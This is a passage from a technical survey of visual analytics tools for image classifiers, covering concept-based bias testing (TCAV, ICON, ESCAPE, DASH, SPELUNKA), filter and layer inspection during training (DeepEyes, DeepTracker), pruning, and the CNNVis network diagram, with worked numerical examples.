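Text search does not have that requirement. If a user suspects that a classifier fails on men with blond hair, they can use VibE to retrieve photographs that match the description from anywhere on the map. They can then remove the wrong matches and compare accuracy on the rest with accuracy on other men and on blond women. But the user has to think of blond men first, and when the clusters follow background colour, the map will not show blond men as a group.

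## Testing and correcting a suspected bias

Slice discovery can find a group of photographs of cats on lawns that a classifier has labelled "dog". A developer might suspect that the network treats grass as evidence for dogs, but the photographs may share something else, such as an animal far from the camera. Several visual analytics systems help users test such a suspicion by measuring how a concept (a property a person can name) affects the network's predictions. Some also help users weaken the effect by editing activations or adding synthetic training images.

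### Turning example pictures into a concept score

The usual test is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on an already trained network, and the concept being tested doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

1. **Collect examples.** The user gathers pictures that show the concept, such as lawns, and a set of random pictures.
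2. **Find the direction.** The program records the activations of both sets at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures.
3. **Measure sensitivity.** For each image of the class under test, the program computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. It multiplies the gradient by the CAV, term by term, and adds up the products: S = ∇h · v. A positive result means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score.
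4. **Count the positive results.** The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is above zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for fur and one for green texture. Pictures of lawns have less fur and more green than random pictures, so the CAV might be (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows this CAV applied to four photographs of dogs.

| Dog photograph | Gradient for fur | Gradient for green | Sensitivity to grass |
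|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For photograph A, the sum is (−0.6 × 1) + (0.8 × 2) = 1.0. Two of the four results are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which means that grass has no consistent effect. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes most images towards the class, and a score near 0 means that it pushes most of them away.

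The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. A concept that slightly raises the dog score in every photograph gets a 1, while one that raises it greatly in half of them and slightly lowers it in the rest gets 0.5. The TCAV score also depends on the layer. At the last feature layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the features, so the gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

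Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with fresh random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a misleadingly high score for dots as a feature of zebras.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions, then tested them on images without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less accurate, and the picture's TCAV score also rose.

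In widely used classifiers, TCAV linked the class "apron" to a concept defined by pictures of women. It also helped explain errors in a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV scores showed that it gave weight to aneurysms, a sign of more advanced disease, when grading mild cases. A doctor who saw this wanted the model to give aneurysms less weight, but TCAV can only measure a concept's influence, not change it.

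### Scores that change from run to run

The choice of random pictures affects the result. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn that the same concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would lead an analyst to opposite conclusions.

Using more random pictures makes the CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N for N random pictures, and they confirmed this on images, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is very close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector flips the sign. If 50 images in a class of 100 are clearly positive, 30 are clearly negative and 20 are borderline, the score can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

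Averaging the scores from several runs works better, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. An analyst with 2,000 random pictures should therefore divide them among many runs to get a stable score, but use them all in one run to get a stable direction, for instance to remove a concept from the activations. *α-TCAV* (2026) reworks the score so that it closely matches the average over many runs and varies less.

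### Scores that reflect a different concept

Averaging does not help if the example pictures contain something besides the concept. Suppose the user's lawn pictures all include dogs. They have more fur than random pictures, so the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (−0.6, 0.8). The four sensitivities become 2.2, 2.0, 0.2 and 1.1, and the TCAV score rises from 0.5 to 1. The network now seems to rely heavily on grass, even though it has not changed.

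One safeguard is to replace the random pictures with a closely related set, such as dogs indoors, so that the linear classifier cannot use fur to tell the sets apart. Kim and colleagues call this relative TCAV. It works for confounding concepts the user has thought of.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* that correlated concepts can badly mislead an audit. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the dark rim of a microscope lens, so the rim's true importance to the classifier was zero. They then added the rim to some melanoma images in the audit set and raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a layer's activations, gave the rim up to 12% of the total importance as the correlation rose. Two scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout.

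Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the concepts together. For each layer, it divides the variation in the activations among the concepts, the correct label and an unexplained remainder. Where two concepts overlap, the one that contributes more gets the shared part. ICON gave the unlearned rim less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. When Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with the rim in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, the rim's share in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%.

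ICON can assess only concepts that the user has labelled, though a large unexplained remainder is a sign that the list may be incomplete. Its rule for overlaps could also understate a real shortcut that is closely tied to a stronger concept. ICON is a useful check on a high TCAV score, but the most direct test is still to change the concept in some images and see whether the predictions change.

### Scores for one image, one class and many classes

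Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) designed ConceptExplainer for people without expertise in deep learning, and its users do not have to collect concept pictures. For each class, the system cuts 50 images into segments of three sizes and clusters the segments by their activations into ten candidate concepts. It then averages the TCAV scores from 20 CAVs per candidate and drops candidates whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. For 143 ImageNet classes, this produced 1,211 concepts.

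For a single class, the system lists the concepts from highest to lowest score, with five sample patches for each. A heat map beside the list has a column for every image, so the user can see how each concept influenced an individual prediction. Clicking on a column opens the image with the relevant segments outlined. To compare several classes, the system shows them as cards side by side, with each concept drawn as a dot positioned by its score. Lines join similar concepts in different classes, such as the stripes of zebras and lionfish.

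In one demonstration, the developers investigated why the network confused tiger cats with tigers. Tiger stripes had the lowest score of any concept for "tiger cat", which is odd for a striped animal. The confusion matrix listed 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that the network had classified as tigers. They did appear to show tigers, so the labels were wrong. The images alone were enough to reveal the mislabelling, and the concept score mainly helped to explain how it affected the network.

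Ten people took part in the user study, nine of them graduate students in computer science. They described the concepts behind a well-recognised class and a poorly recognised one, compared two similar classes, and looked for features shared by seven kinds of vehicle. They then explored freely and rated the system favourably. Two participants noticed the mislabelled tigers without prompting. But the study did not compare the system with another, and Huang and colleagues report ratings and comments rather than how often participants' conclusions were correct.

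The scores puzzled some participants. One asked why the network had correctly recognised cabs when every concept had a negative influence. The likely reason is that sensitivity measures the effect of adding a little more of a concept, not how much the concept already contributes. A network can classify an image as a cab with high confidence even if slightly more "wheel" would lower the cab score.

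### Marking a concept and removing it with ESCAPE

In ESCAPE, by Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), the user picks two classes, such as cats and dogs, and selects a region of a UMAP map where mistakes are common. The system sorts the images in that region into four panels by true and predicted class, which makes it easier to notice, for example, that the cats mistaken for dogs are on grass. It then cuts the images into segments. When the user clicks on a segment of grass, the system selects similar segments, and the user removes any that do not belong and names the concept.

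ESCAPE represents the concept as the average of the patches' feature vectors. It first measures how strongly the concept is associated with one class in the training data. It scores each training image by its similarity to the concept, with some weight on whether the concept stands out from others in the same image. It then subtracts the total score for cats from the total for dogs, so a positive result means that grass is associated with dogs. A second measure uses the TCAV approach to estimate whether the concept pushes misclassified images towards the wrong class. ESCAPE plots both measures, because a concept that is common among dogs but does not contribute to errors may not need correcting.

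To weaken the association, the program takes the training images most associated with the concept and removes the concept's direction from their feature vectors:

v′ = v − (v · c / c · c) c

Here v is the image's vector and c is the concept's. Suppose a dog on grass has activations of 3 for fur and 4 for green. If the grass concept is (0, 2), the formula gives (3, 0), which removes the green and leaves the fur. But if the user's patches include some of the dogs' fur, the concept might be (1, 2), and the formula then gives (0.8, −0.4), which removes most of the evidence for the dog as well.

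Ahn and colleagues compared this repair with the same edit applied to randomly chosen images.

| Images | Concept removed | Training images edited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After editing random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, with added biases | Grass | 200 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Cats and dogs, with added biases | Person | 100 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Cats and dogs, original | Grass | 400 | 88.0% | 88.7% | 87.8% |
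| Cats and dogs, original | Cage | 200 | 88.0% | 88.7% | 87.8% |
| Faces, by gender | Smiling | 300 | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Faces, by gender | Eyeglasses | 600 | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Trains and aeroplanes | Straight lines | 50 | 81.3% | 82.0% | 81.1% |

Every targeted edit raised accuracy and every random edit lowered it, so the choice of images mattered. But the gains are small, and the table gives one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs. The overall figures also don't show how many more cats on grass the network now recognises.

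The evidence that ESCAPE helps people find biases is stronger. Ahn and colleagues planted five biases in the cat and dog photographs and asked 22 people to look for them. Eleven used ESCAPE, and 11 used a confusion matrix with a list of images. Eight of the ESCAPE users noticed that cages were associated with cats, compared with two of the others. Seven ESCAPE users and one of the others noticed that grass was associated with dogs. Almost no one in either group noticed two subtler colour biases.

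### Breaking the correlation with synthetic images

DASH, by Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2022), corrects the training data rather than the activations. In their fruit example, the training images separate by colour in a t-SNE map, and the misclassified validation images include green bananas. For a green orange that the network classified as an apple, the Grad-CAM heat map highlights the area around the fruit instead of the fruit itself.

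DASH includes XploreGAN, a generative network that clusters images by appearance and can transfer the look of one cluster to an image from another. Instead of having to describe the suspected factor in words, the user chooses the number of clusters, picks one with the missing look and selects a source image. The generator could, for example, turn a yellow banana green while keeping its shape. The user checks the new images, adds them to the training set under the correct label and retrains the classifier.

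Ten people who studied or worked in computer vision tried this on two small data sets with planted biases.

| Images | Planted bias | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy reached | Average number of retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 cartoon characters | Sunglasses | Under 55% | 90%, by all ten participants | 2.1 |
| 450 photographs of fruit | Colour | Under 55% | 65%, by seven participants | 3.3 |

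The cartoon result is too large to be luck, but it comes from simple drawings with one obvious bias. On real photographs, even the successful participants' networks could still be wrong about a third of the time. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the data sets were small and the biases simple. The study also had no control group that added ordinary distorted copies of the images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from breaking the correlation behind the bias.

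Synthetic images can introduce a new shortcut. If a developer adds 200 generated green bananas but no generated apples or oranges, any faint texture the generator leaves will appear only in banana images, and the classifier can learn to use it to identify bananas. Generating a similar number of images for every class would make the texture uninformative. DASH lets users inspect the images before training and return to an earlier classifier if retraining fails, but a person may not see a texture that a network can detect.

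In the more recent *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cluster the images within each group, such as blond men, and adapt a text-to-image diffusion model to each cluster. They use the images these models generate to build a training set with groups of equal size. The classifier trains on this set first and then on the original photographs, so that its features match real images.

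That second stage guards against artefacts, but it also exposes the classifier to the original correlation again. The results suggest that the benefit of the first stage still lasts. The method performed about as well as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and better when the bias was severe, but it requires someone to identify the groups beforehand.

### When another shortcut remains

When one shortcut is removed, a network may rely more on another instead of learning what the label means. If dogs in the training set usually appear on grass and usually wear a leash, adding images of cats on grass makes grass less useful for recognizing dogs, but the leash remains as useful as before. Retraining may then increase the network's reliance on leashes. Accuracy could rise for cats on grass and fall for dogs without a leash, with little change in average accuracy.

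ESCAPE and DASH were not tested for this. Ahn and colleagues leave open whether concepts amplify or cancel one another, although some of their participants suspected combinations, such as a black coat with no person in the picture. DASH's Trace View is a partial safeguard. It draws a line for each image whose result changed between two versions of the classifier, using one colour for corrected errors and another for new ones. If most of the new errors show dogs without a leash, the user knows what to fix next. A developer can also recompute the scores of all suspected concepts after each repair, not just the corrected one.

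### Associations that nobody suspected

Before a concept can be tested, a person has to think of it or a program has to propose it from image segments. This limitation is a particular problem with vision-language models such as CLIP, which people use to search for images with any words they like. SPELUNKA, by Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), looks for unexpected associations in such searches without labels or a list of suspected biases.

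A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and attributes from the captions. The program then ranks the images by how well the tested model matches them to a query, and compares the top results with the whole collection. If a smile appears in 30% of all captions but 45% of captions for the top results, the tested model associates the query with smiling. To filter out chance differences, the program resamples the images 1,000 times and keeps only associations where the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

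Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces with the model AIMv2 and found that smiling faces were overrepresented in the results for "good person". They removed the smiling direction from the model's vectors, using the same kind of projection as ESCAPE, and the share of smiling faces in the results fell to about their share of the collection. For the query "person", Asian women's share of the model's top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the collection. Across several models, 14 of 15 associations were in the same direction on a second set of faces.

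The captioning model may have biases too. Parent and colleagues show that the observed difference equals the true one multiplied by (α − β), where α is how often captions mention a feature that is present and β is how often they mention one that is absent. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 12. As long as α exceeds β, captioning errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it.

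This argument depends on the captioner making errors at the same rate in the top results as in the whole collection. Suppose half of the men and half of the women smile, but captions mention 80% of the women's smiles and only 40% of the men's. In a collection with equal numbers of each, 30% of captions mention a smile. If the top results are all women, 40% of their captions mention one, and the model seems to favour smiling when it actually favours women. Parent and colleagues got broadly similar results with three captioning models. This makes such a mistake less likely, but the three captioners could share a bias.

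SPELUNKA's evaluation also tested whether the associations predict which images a model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 associations per query, the AUROC averaged 0.93. This shows that the associations capture what the model favours, but such a preference is not necessarily a fault. A search for jewellery should favour rings, for example. SPELUNKA does not judge whether an association is harmful or irrelevant to the query, so a person has to decide which ones to correct.

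## Finding idle filters and oversized layers during training

A developer designing an image model must decide how many layers it needs and how many filters to put in each. This is largely trial and error, and each trial can take hours or weeks because the network has to train before the effect of a change is clear. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for judging the layers during training. An earlier tool, CNNVis, could not do this because it needed hours of preprocessing.

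DeepEyes runs the training itself and updates its displays as it goes. Its developers designed it for five tasks:

1. **Find stable layers**, which have settled enough to be worth examining.
2. **Find degenerate filters**, which contribute nothing and can go.
3. **Find undetected patterns**, a sign that the network may need more filters or layers.
4. **Find oversized layers**, which have more filters than they use.
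5. **Find unnecessary or missing layers.**

The usual curves of error and accuracy don't help much with these tasks, because they describe the network as a whole.

### Counting the filters that respond

Training processes images in small groups called mini-batches. DeepEyes samples image patches from each mini-batch and records how strongly every filter in a layer responds to each patch. It then estimates how many filters share the response to each patch.

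1. **Normalise.** Divide each activation by the total, so that the results add up to 1: pᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ.
2. **Compute the perplexity.** As in t-SNE, this is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits.
3. **Add the patch to a histogram.** The histogram has 30 bins by default and runs from 1 to the number of filters in the layer.

Suppose a layer has four filters, and their activations on a patch are in the proportions 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The entropy is 1.5 bits and the perplexity is 2.83. The perplexity would be 1 if only one filter responded and 4 if all four responded equally. If training changes the proportions to 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the perplexity drops to 1.89 and the patch moves left in the histogram. Pezzotti and colleagues interpret a shift to the left as the layer getting better at detecting specific patterns, and they consider the layer stable when the histogram stops moving.

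The demonstration used a small network for handwritten digits. After 10 mini-batches, the first layer's histogram was moving left and the second layer's was moving right, because the second layer was responding to changes in the first. After 80, the second layer was also becoming more specific. After 300, the first layer was stable and the second was shifting only slightly.

A steady histogram is a reasonable cue to inspect a layer, but it does not prove that the filters have stopped changing. If two filters swapped the patterns they detect, the histogram would stay the same. Normalising also discards the strength of the response. Activations of 10, 5, 5 and 0 give the same perplexity as 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, although the second patch barely activates the layer.

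### Dead filters, undetected patches and duplicates

Once a layer is stable, the user can examine it in three linked views.

The **Activation Heatmap** has one square per filter, coloured by the filter's highest activation so far. A filter that never responds is dead. Users can switch the colours to show how often each filter responds, which reveals filters that are active on every patch. These are also useless, since their response does not distinguish one patch from another. A filter can die after reaching a high activation, so its square shrinks if the filter has not recently come close to its maximum.

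By default, a filter counts as active when its activation exceeds half of the highest activation in the layer. If the highest activation is 8, a filter that peaks at 3 never counts as active. That filter may still be useful, because the next layer can multiply its output by a large weight.

The **Input Map** is a projection of the sampled patches. DeepEyes positions them by the activations that enter the layer, then draws circles on top to show how strongly the layer's filters respond. This lets the user compare the layer's input with its output. If no filter responds strongly in some region of the map, the layer does not detect the patches there. That may be harmless, as in the digit network, where those patches were blank background.

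The **Filter Map** places filters close together if they respond to the same patches. It measures the similarity of two filters, with activations a and b, by the weighted Jaccard formula

φ = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

where both sums run over the sampled patches. The table compares four invented filters.

| Filter | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
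| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0/11 = 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Many highly similar filters suggest that the layer is too large, but the formula can underrate duplicates. Filter D always gives exactly half the response of filter A, so the next layer could compensate for removing D by adjusting its weight for A. Yet D gets a lower similarity score than B, which responds to a patch that A does not.

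Each point on the map represents a filter. The point's colour shows which class activates the filter most, and its size shows how closely the filter is tied to that class. Large points clustered by colour suggest that the network can already separate those classes at this layer.

### What DeepEyes revealed in three networks

The digit network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters, followed by two fully connected layers, with 500 and 10 filters. In a fully connected layer, each filter receives every activation from the previous layer. After 100 mini-batches, ten of the 20 filters in the first layer had very low activations, and several others responded to everything. The 500-filter layer also contained dead and duplicate filters. However, a filter associated with the digit 5 also responded strongly to 3s, so the network still needed its last layer to separate the digits.

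Pezzotti and colleagues cut the first layer of the DeepEyes network from 20 filters to 10 and the layer of 500 to 100, and accuracy stayed at 98.2%. The smaller network was adequate, but this doesn't show that the displays were necessary to find it. Handwritten digits need very few filters, so a developer who halved the first layer without looking at the displays might have done just as well. In *CNNPruner*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) let a program shrink another digit network from 96 convolutional filters to 14 with a target accuracy of 98.5%.

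The second network detected dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. The Input Map for its first fully connected layer, which shows the activations entering that layer, already separated dividing cells from the rest, so the convolutional layers must have produced most of the separation. Pezzotti and colleagues removed the fully connected layer and retrained the network, and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The network's original designers said they had reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications. This is better evidence that DeepEyes can save time, though the accuracy figure does not show whether the smaller network missed more dividing cells and raised fewer false alarms.

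The third was AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012 trained to recognise objects. Developers were retraining it to recognise 20 visual styles, such as "romantic" and "vintage". The colour and edge detectors in its first layer were still useful, but in the fifth layer a growing number of patches activated no filter. Many came from "geometric compositions", images with large areas of uniform colour that the original training set had lacked. The fifth layer also had a face detector, which helped little because faces appear in many styles. These findings suggest that the layer needed to learn new patterns. Pezzotti and colleagues did not test a remedy, so it is unclear whether one would have raised the network's accuracy of 34.5%.

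They acknowledge that the maps' colours do not work for large numbers of classes and that projection errors may affect what users see. They also leave residual networks for future work. In a residual network, shortcuts add a layer's input to its output, so information can get through even if the layer does nothing. Most large image models, including vision transformers, now use such shortcuts. AlexNet has eight layers, and it is unclear whether a person could keep up with the same four displays for a network with 40 or more.

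### Looking back over a full training run

In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) studied a much larger network, the 50-layer ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet for about 1.2 million mini-batches. Recording everything would have taken petabytes, so they saved the network's weights and its predictions for 50,000 validation images every 1,600 mini-batches, which took about one terabyte. Users explore this record after training.

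DeepTracker shows the training record on three faces of a cube. One face has a coloured strip for each class, showing how its error rate changed. Another shows how much each filter's weights changed. The third face connects the two by marking the filters that changed most when many images of a class suddenly switched between right and wrong answers.

Experts noticed that two of the 64 filters in the first layer had not changed at all during training. They suspected that overly large steps at the start of training had disabled them. Switching off both filters had no effect on overall performance, but when the experts switched off random other filters in that layer, the network misclassified a few thousand more images. The digit experiment in DeepEyes did not include this kind of comparison.

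The same test did not support some of the experts' other ideas. Two filters had changed sharply while the network was unusually good at recognising gongs, so the experts guessed that they were important for that class. Switching them off made no difference to the network's performance on gongs or overall. Switching off a few filters in a middle layer that kept changing strongly late in training also made no difference. Large changes are therefore a poor guide to which filters a network needs. However, the test can understate a filter's importance, because other filters in a residual network may compensate for a missing one.

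Liu and colleagues say there is still a gap between finding such patterns and making training faster. The experts could not explain some of the patterns, even after further tests.

### When a silent filter is really dead

A dead filter outputs zero for every image, so its weights receive little or no gradient and training has almost no way to revive it. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tracked the 3,904 filters of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The number of dead filters jumped early in training, especially when the training steps were large, and few recovered.

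A dead filter is one that does not activate on any input in the training set. DeepEyes checks only a sample of patches, so a useful filter that rarely activates can look dead. If a filter responds to one patch in 1,000, a random sample of 500 patches has about a 61% chance of containing none that activate it.

A filter can also be silent for most classes and important for one. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the share of dead units in one late layer rose towards the end of training, from 19% to 26% on handwritten digits and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. But across the data sets, 51% to 79% of the layer's units were dead for some classes and alive for others. A developer should check a silent filter on every class before deleting it.

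Other units are inactive on almost all inputs. *Aurora* (2026) describes a language model in which about 28% of the neurons in the first dense layer were dead. Nearly all the dead neurons found in the model were dead on every data set tested.

### Pruning with a person in charge

Pruning means removing parts of a trained or partly trained network to make it smaller and faster. CNNPruner helps a person choose which filters to remove. It estimates each filter's sensitivity, which is how much the network's error would change without that filter:

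sensitivity ≈ |f × ∂L/∂f|

Here f is the filter's output and L is the error that training is meant to reduce. A filter with an output of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has a product of 0.6, while one with an output of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 has a product of 0.05. The second filter would look brighter in an activation heatmap, but removing it should do less harm.

CNNPruner repeats the calculation five times and measures how much each filter's rank varies. Unimportant filters tend to have unstable ranks, because their sensitivities are so small that random variation can reorder them. The user sets a cutoff with a slider, removes the filters below it, and retrains the network briefly. If accuracy recovers easily, the user can make another large cut, but the next cut should be smaller if accuracy fluctuates. The user can also return to an earlier version of the network through a tree of saved versions.

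In one case, this reduced a cat-and-dog classifier from 2,200 filters to 182 and from 26.30 megabytes to 188 kilobytes, while accuracy fell from 92.76% to 92.64%. The retraining took 91 passes through the data, compared with 110 when a program halved the number of filters each time before the final adjustments. However, this compares only one run of each method, and a program could also make smaller cuts when accuracy fluctuates.

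Another case gives a better reason to involve a person. Li and colleagues pruned a six-class scene classifier and noticed that accuracy on "buildings" had dropped sharply, although overall accuracy had hardly changed. They visualized what each filter responded to in misclassified buildings. The pruning plan had removed two filters that seemed to capture buildings clearly and kept two that looked noisier, so they swapped the two pairs. They then ran the original and revised plans ten times each.

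| Average over ten runs | Original plan | Plan after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| Accuracy on all scenes | 85.18% | 85.30% |

The swap made the network better at classifying buildings but worse at classifying other scenes. The counts of changed predictions imply that it classified about 21 more buildings correctly but only about four more images in total, so it classified about 17 fewer correctly across the other five classes. The swap may still be worthwhile if buildings matter most.

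The explanation for the improvement is less certain. Li and colleagues made the pictures with guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test for saliency maps. They also chose the filters by inspecting test images and did not try swapping other pairs. The experiment shows that the new plan was better for buildings, but another pair might have worked as well.

### Scores that prune without anyone looking

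Many pruning methods use a score to choose what to remove. One of the simplest scores, *average percentage of zeros*, measures how often a filter outputs zero, which automates the search for dead filters in the Activation Heatmap. A filter that outputs zero at 950 of 1,000 positions scores 95% and is a strong candidate for removal. *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) includes this score in its review. Scoring filters this way is similar to judging them by eye. *Iterative Activation-based Structured Pruning* (2022) justifies removing weak filters by inspecting 16 activation maps, some of them nearly blank, and then uses the same idea in an automatic method.

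Dufort-Labbé and colleagues go further and encourage filters to die. During training, their method pushes activations towards zero and adds noise to the weights of live filters, then periodically deletes those that have died. On ResNet-50, it removed about 80% of the weights. The pruned network reached 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the full network and 68.7% for the best competing method tested. Training also took 19% less time than training the full network.

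*DADP* (Deshpande, 2026) scores each connection by multiplying the activation coming in by the error gradient at the other end. It permanently removes connections whose average score is too low, and deletes a filter once it has no connections left. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small photographs, the early layers kept all their filters, while one late layer shrank from 512 filters to 69. This fits the idea that a ten-class problem needs basic edge and colour detectors but few complex ones. The evidence is limited because the full network was only 76.06% accurate, while well-trained versions exceed 90% on the same images.

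Deshpande also measures a layer's effective rank, which resembles the perplexity in DeepEyes but can expose duplicate filters that a perplexity histogram would miss. The calculation finds the independent directions in which the layer's activations vary across images, then applies the perplexity formula to the share of the variation along each one. If a layer has 100 identical filters, every patch that activates them has a perplexity of 100 because they all respond equally, but the layer's effective rank is 1 because they always vary together.

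### Deciding which layers to remove

Automatic methods can also look for unnecessary layers, which is the last of DeepEyes's five tasks. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) compares the vectors entering a layer with those leaving it, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 5), the similarity is 0.99, so the layer changes little and may be safe to remove. If it turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), the similarity is 0.

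They tested this on DINOv2-Giant, a vision transformer with 40 blocks, each combining an attention layer with a small feed-forward network. Removing eight blocks without retraining reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms and let the model process 24% more images per second. For a new data set, their program tries different ways of pruning a model, trains a new final layer for each, and keeps the version that performs best on validation images. Across models, this reduced computation by 13% to 27% on average, and the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.0.

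Xiang, Wu and Bai (2026), in *Entropy Reveals Block Importance in Masked Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, score each block's importance without using images. They sort a block's weights into intervals by value, compute the entropy of the counts in each interval, and remove the blocks with the lowest entropy. To check the ranking, they removed each of the 12 blocks in a video model in turn and retrained the rest.

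| Block removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 91.78% |
| 1 | 46.73% |
| 2 | 90.58% |
| 4 | 74.65% |
| 12 | 91.29% |

The entropy ranking closely matched the damage each removal caused. The results also suggest that judging layers by how well they separate classes has limits. Classes are usually still mixed in early layers, so an Input Map would probably not have shown that the first block was essential and the second nearly dispensable.

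No score works best every time, according to *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (2025), which recommends trying several and comparing the results. The buildings example is a reason to compare accuracy class by class as well.

### What people still watch

People still monitor training by eye, but mostly through charts of summary numbers. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) notes that loss (the error that training reduces) and accuracy are still the standard diagnostics for image networks. It warns that accuracy can level off while the layers are still changing, and proposes measures that track each layer's activations over time.

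Large AI developers also want more detail about layers. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to buy Neptune, whose tools help researchers compare thousands of training runs and analyse metrics across layers. The announcement does not mention inspecting individual filters.

Live displays of individual units are still used in teaching. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool for newcomers that shows activations and weight updates as a network trains, along with the equation for each neuron. It works with fully connected networks, which can be small enough for a person to follow every unit.

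## Tracing features from layer to layer

Unlike a small teaching network, an image classifier may have thousands of neurons and millions of connections, so a display has to combine many of them to show how one layer builds on another. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a system that does this for trained CNNs. The team designed it over twelve months with six deep learning experts, three of whom co-wrote the paper. In CNNVis, a neuron is either a filter or a unit in a fully connected layer.

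### How CNNVis draws a network

1. **Group the layers.** The program divides the network at its pooling layers, which shrink the activation maps, and shows one representative layer from each group. Users can expand a group to see the rest.
2. **Average each neuron's activation by class.** With ten classes, this describes each neuron by ten numbers.
3. **Cluster the neurons.** Neurons with similar averages go into the same cluster, on the assumption that they play similar roles.
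4. **Draw each cluster as a node.** The node is a rectangle filled with the image patches that most activate its neurons. More important neurons get larger patches. Users can switch to a coloured table with a row for each neuron and a column for each class.
5. **Combine the connections.** For each pair of clusters in successive layers, the program averages the positive weights and the negative weights separately.
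6. **Bundle connections of similar strength.** Green lines show positive weights and red lines show negative ones.

Suppose the classes are cars, trucks and birds, and three neurons have average activations of (4, 3, 0), (5, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 6). The first two go into one cluster, which responds to vehicles, and the third goes into another.

Step 5 averages positive and negative weights separately because strong weights of opposite sign can cancel. For example, connection weights of 0.8, 0.6, −0.7 and −0.7 between two clusters average to zero, which would make the clusters look unconnected. The separate averages, 0.7 and −0.7, show that one cluster has strong positive and negative effects on the other.

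To bundle the lines, the program finds the strongest average and collects others of the same sign and similar strength. Among these, it looks for a set of input clusters that all connect to the same set of output clusters, and routes their lines through a small node between the layers. Connecting three inputs to four outputs this way takes seven lines instead of 12. The program repeats this with the next strongest connections and hides the weakest by default. Liu and colleagues first tried bundling lines by screen position, but the experts found that this mixed strong connections with weak ones.

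### Depth, width and a failed training run

The experts tried CNNVis on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They started with a network of ten convolutional layers and compared it with versions of different depths and widths.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Relative width | Test error | What the expert saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 1 | 11.33% | Clusters in the last convolutional layer each matched one class |
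| Shallow | 7 | 1 | 11.94% | Many more mixed clusters in the last convolutional layer |
| Deep | 20 | 1 | 14.77% | Several successive layers with almost entirely positive weights |
| Widest | 10 | 4 | 12.33% | Near-duplicate neurons in the early layers |
| Narrowest | 10 | 0.25 | 17.39% | Mixed clusters of cars and trucks in the last convolutional layer |

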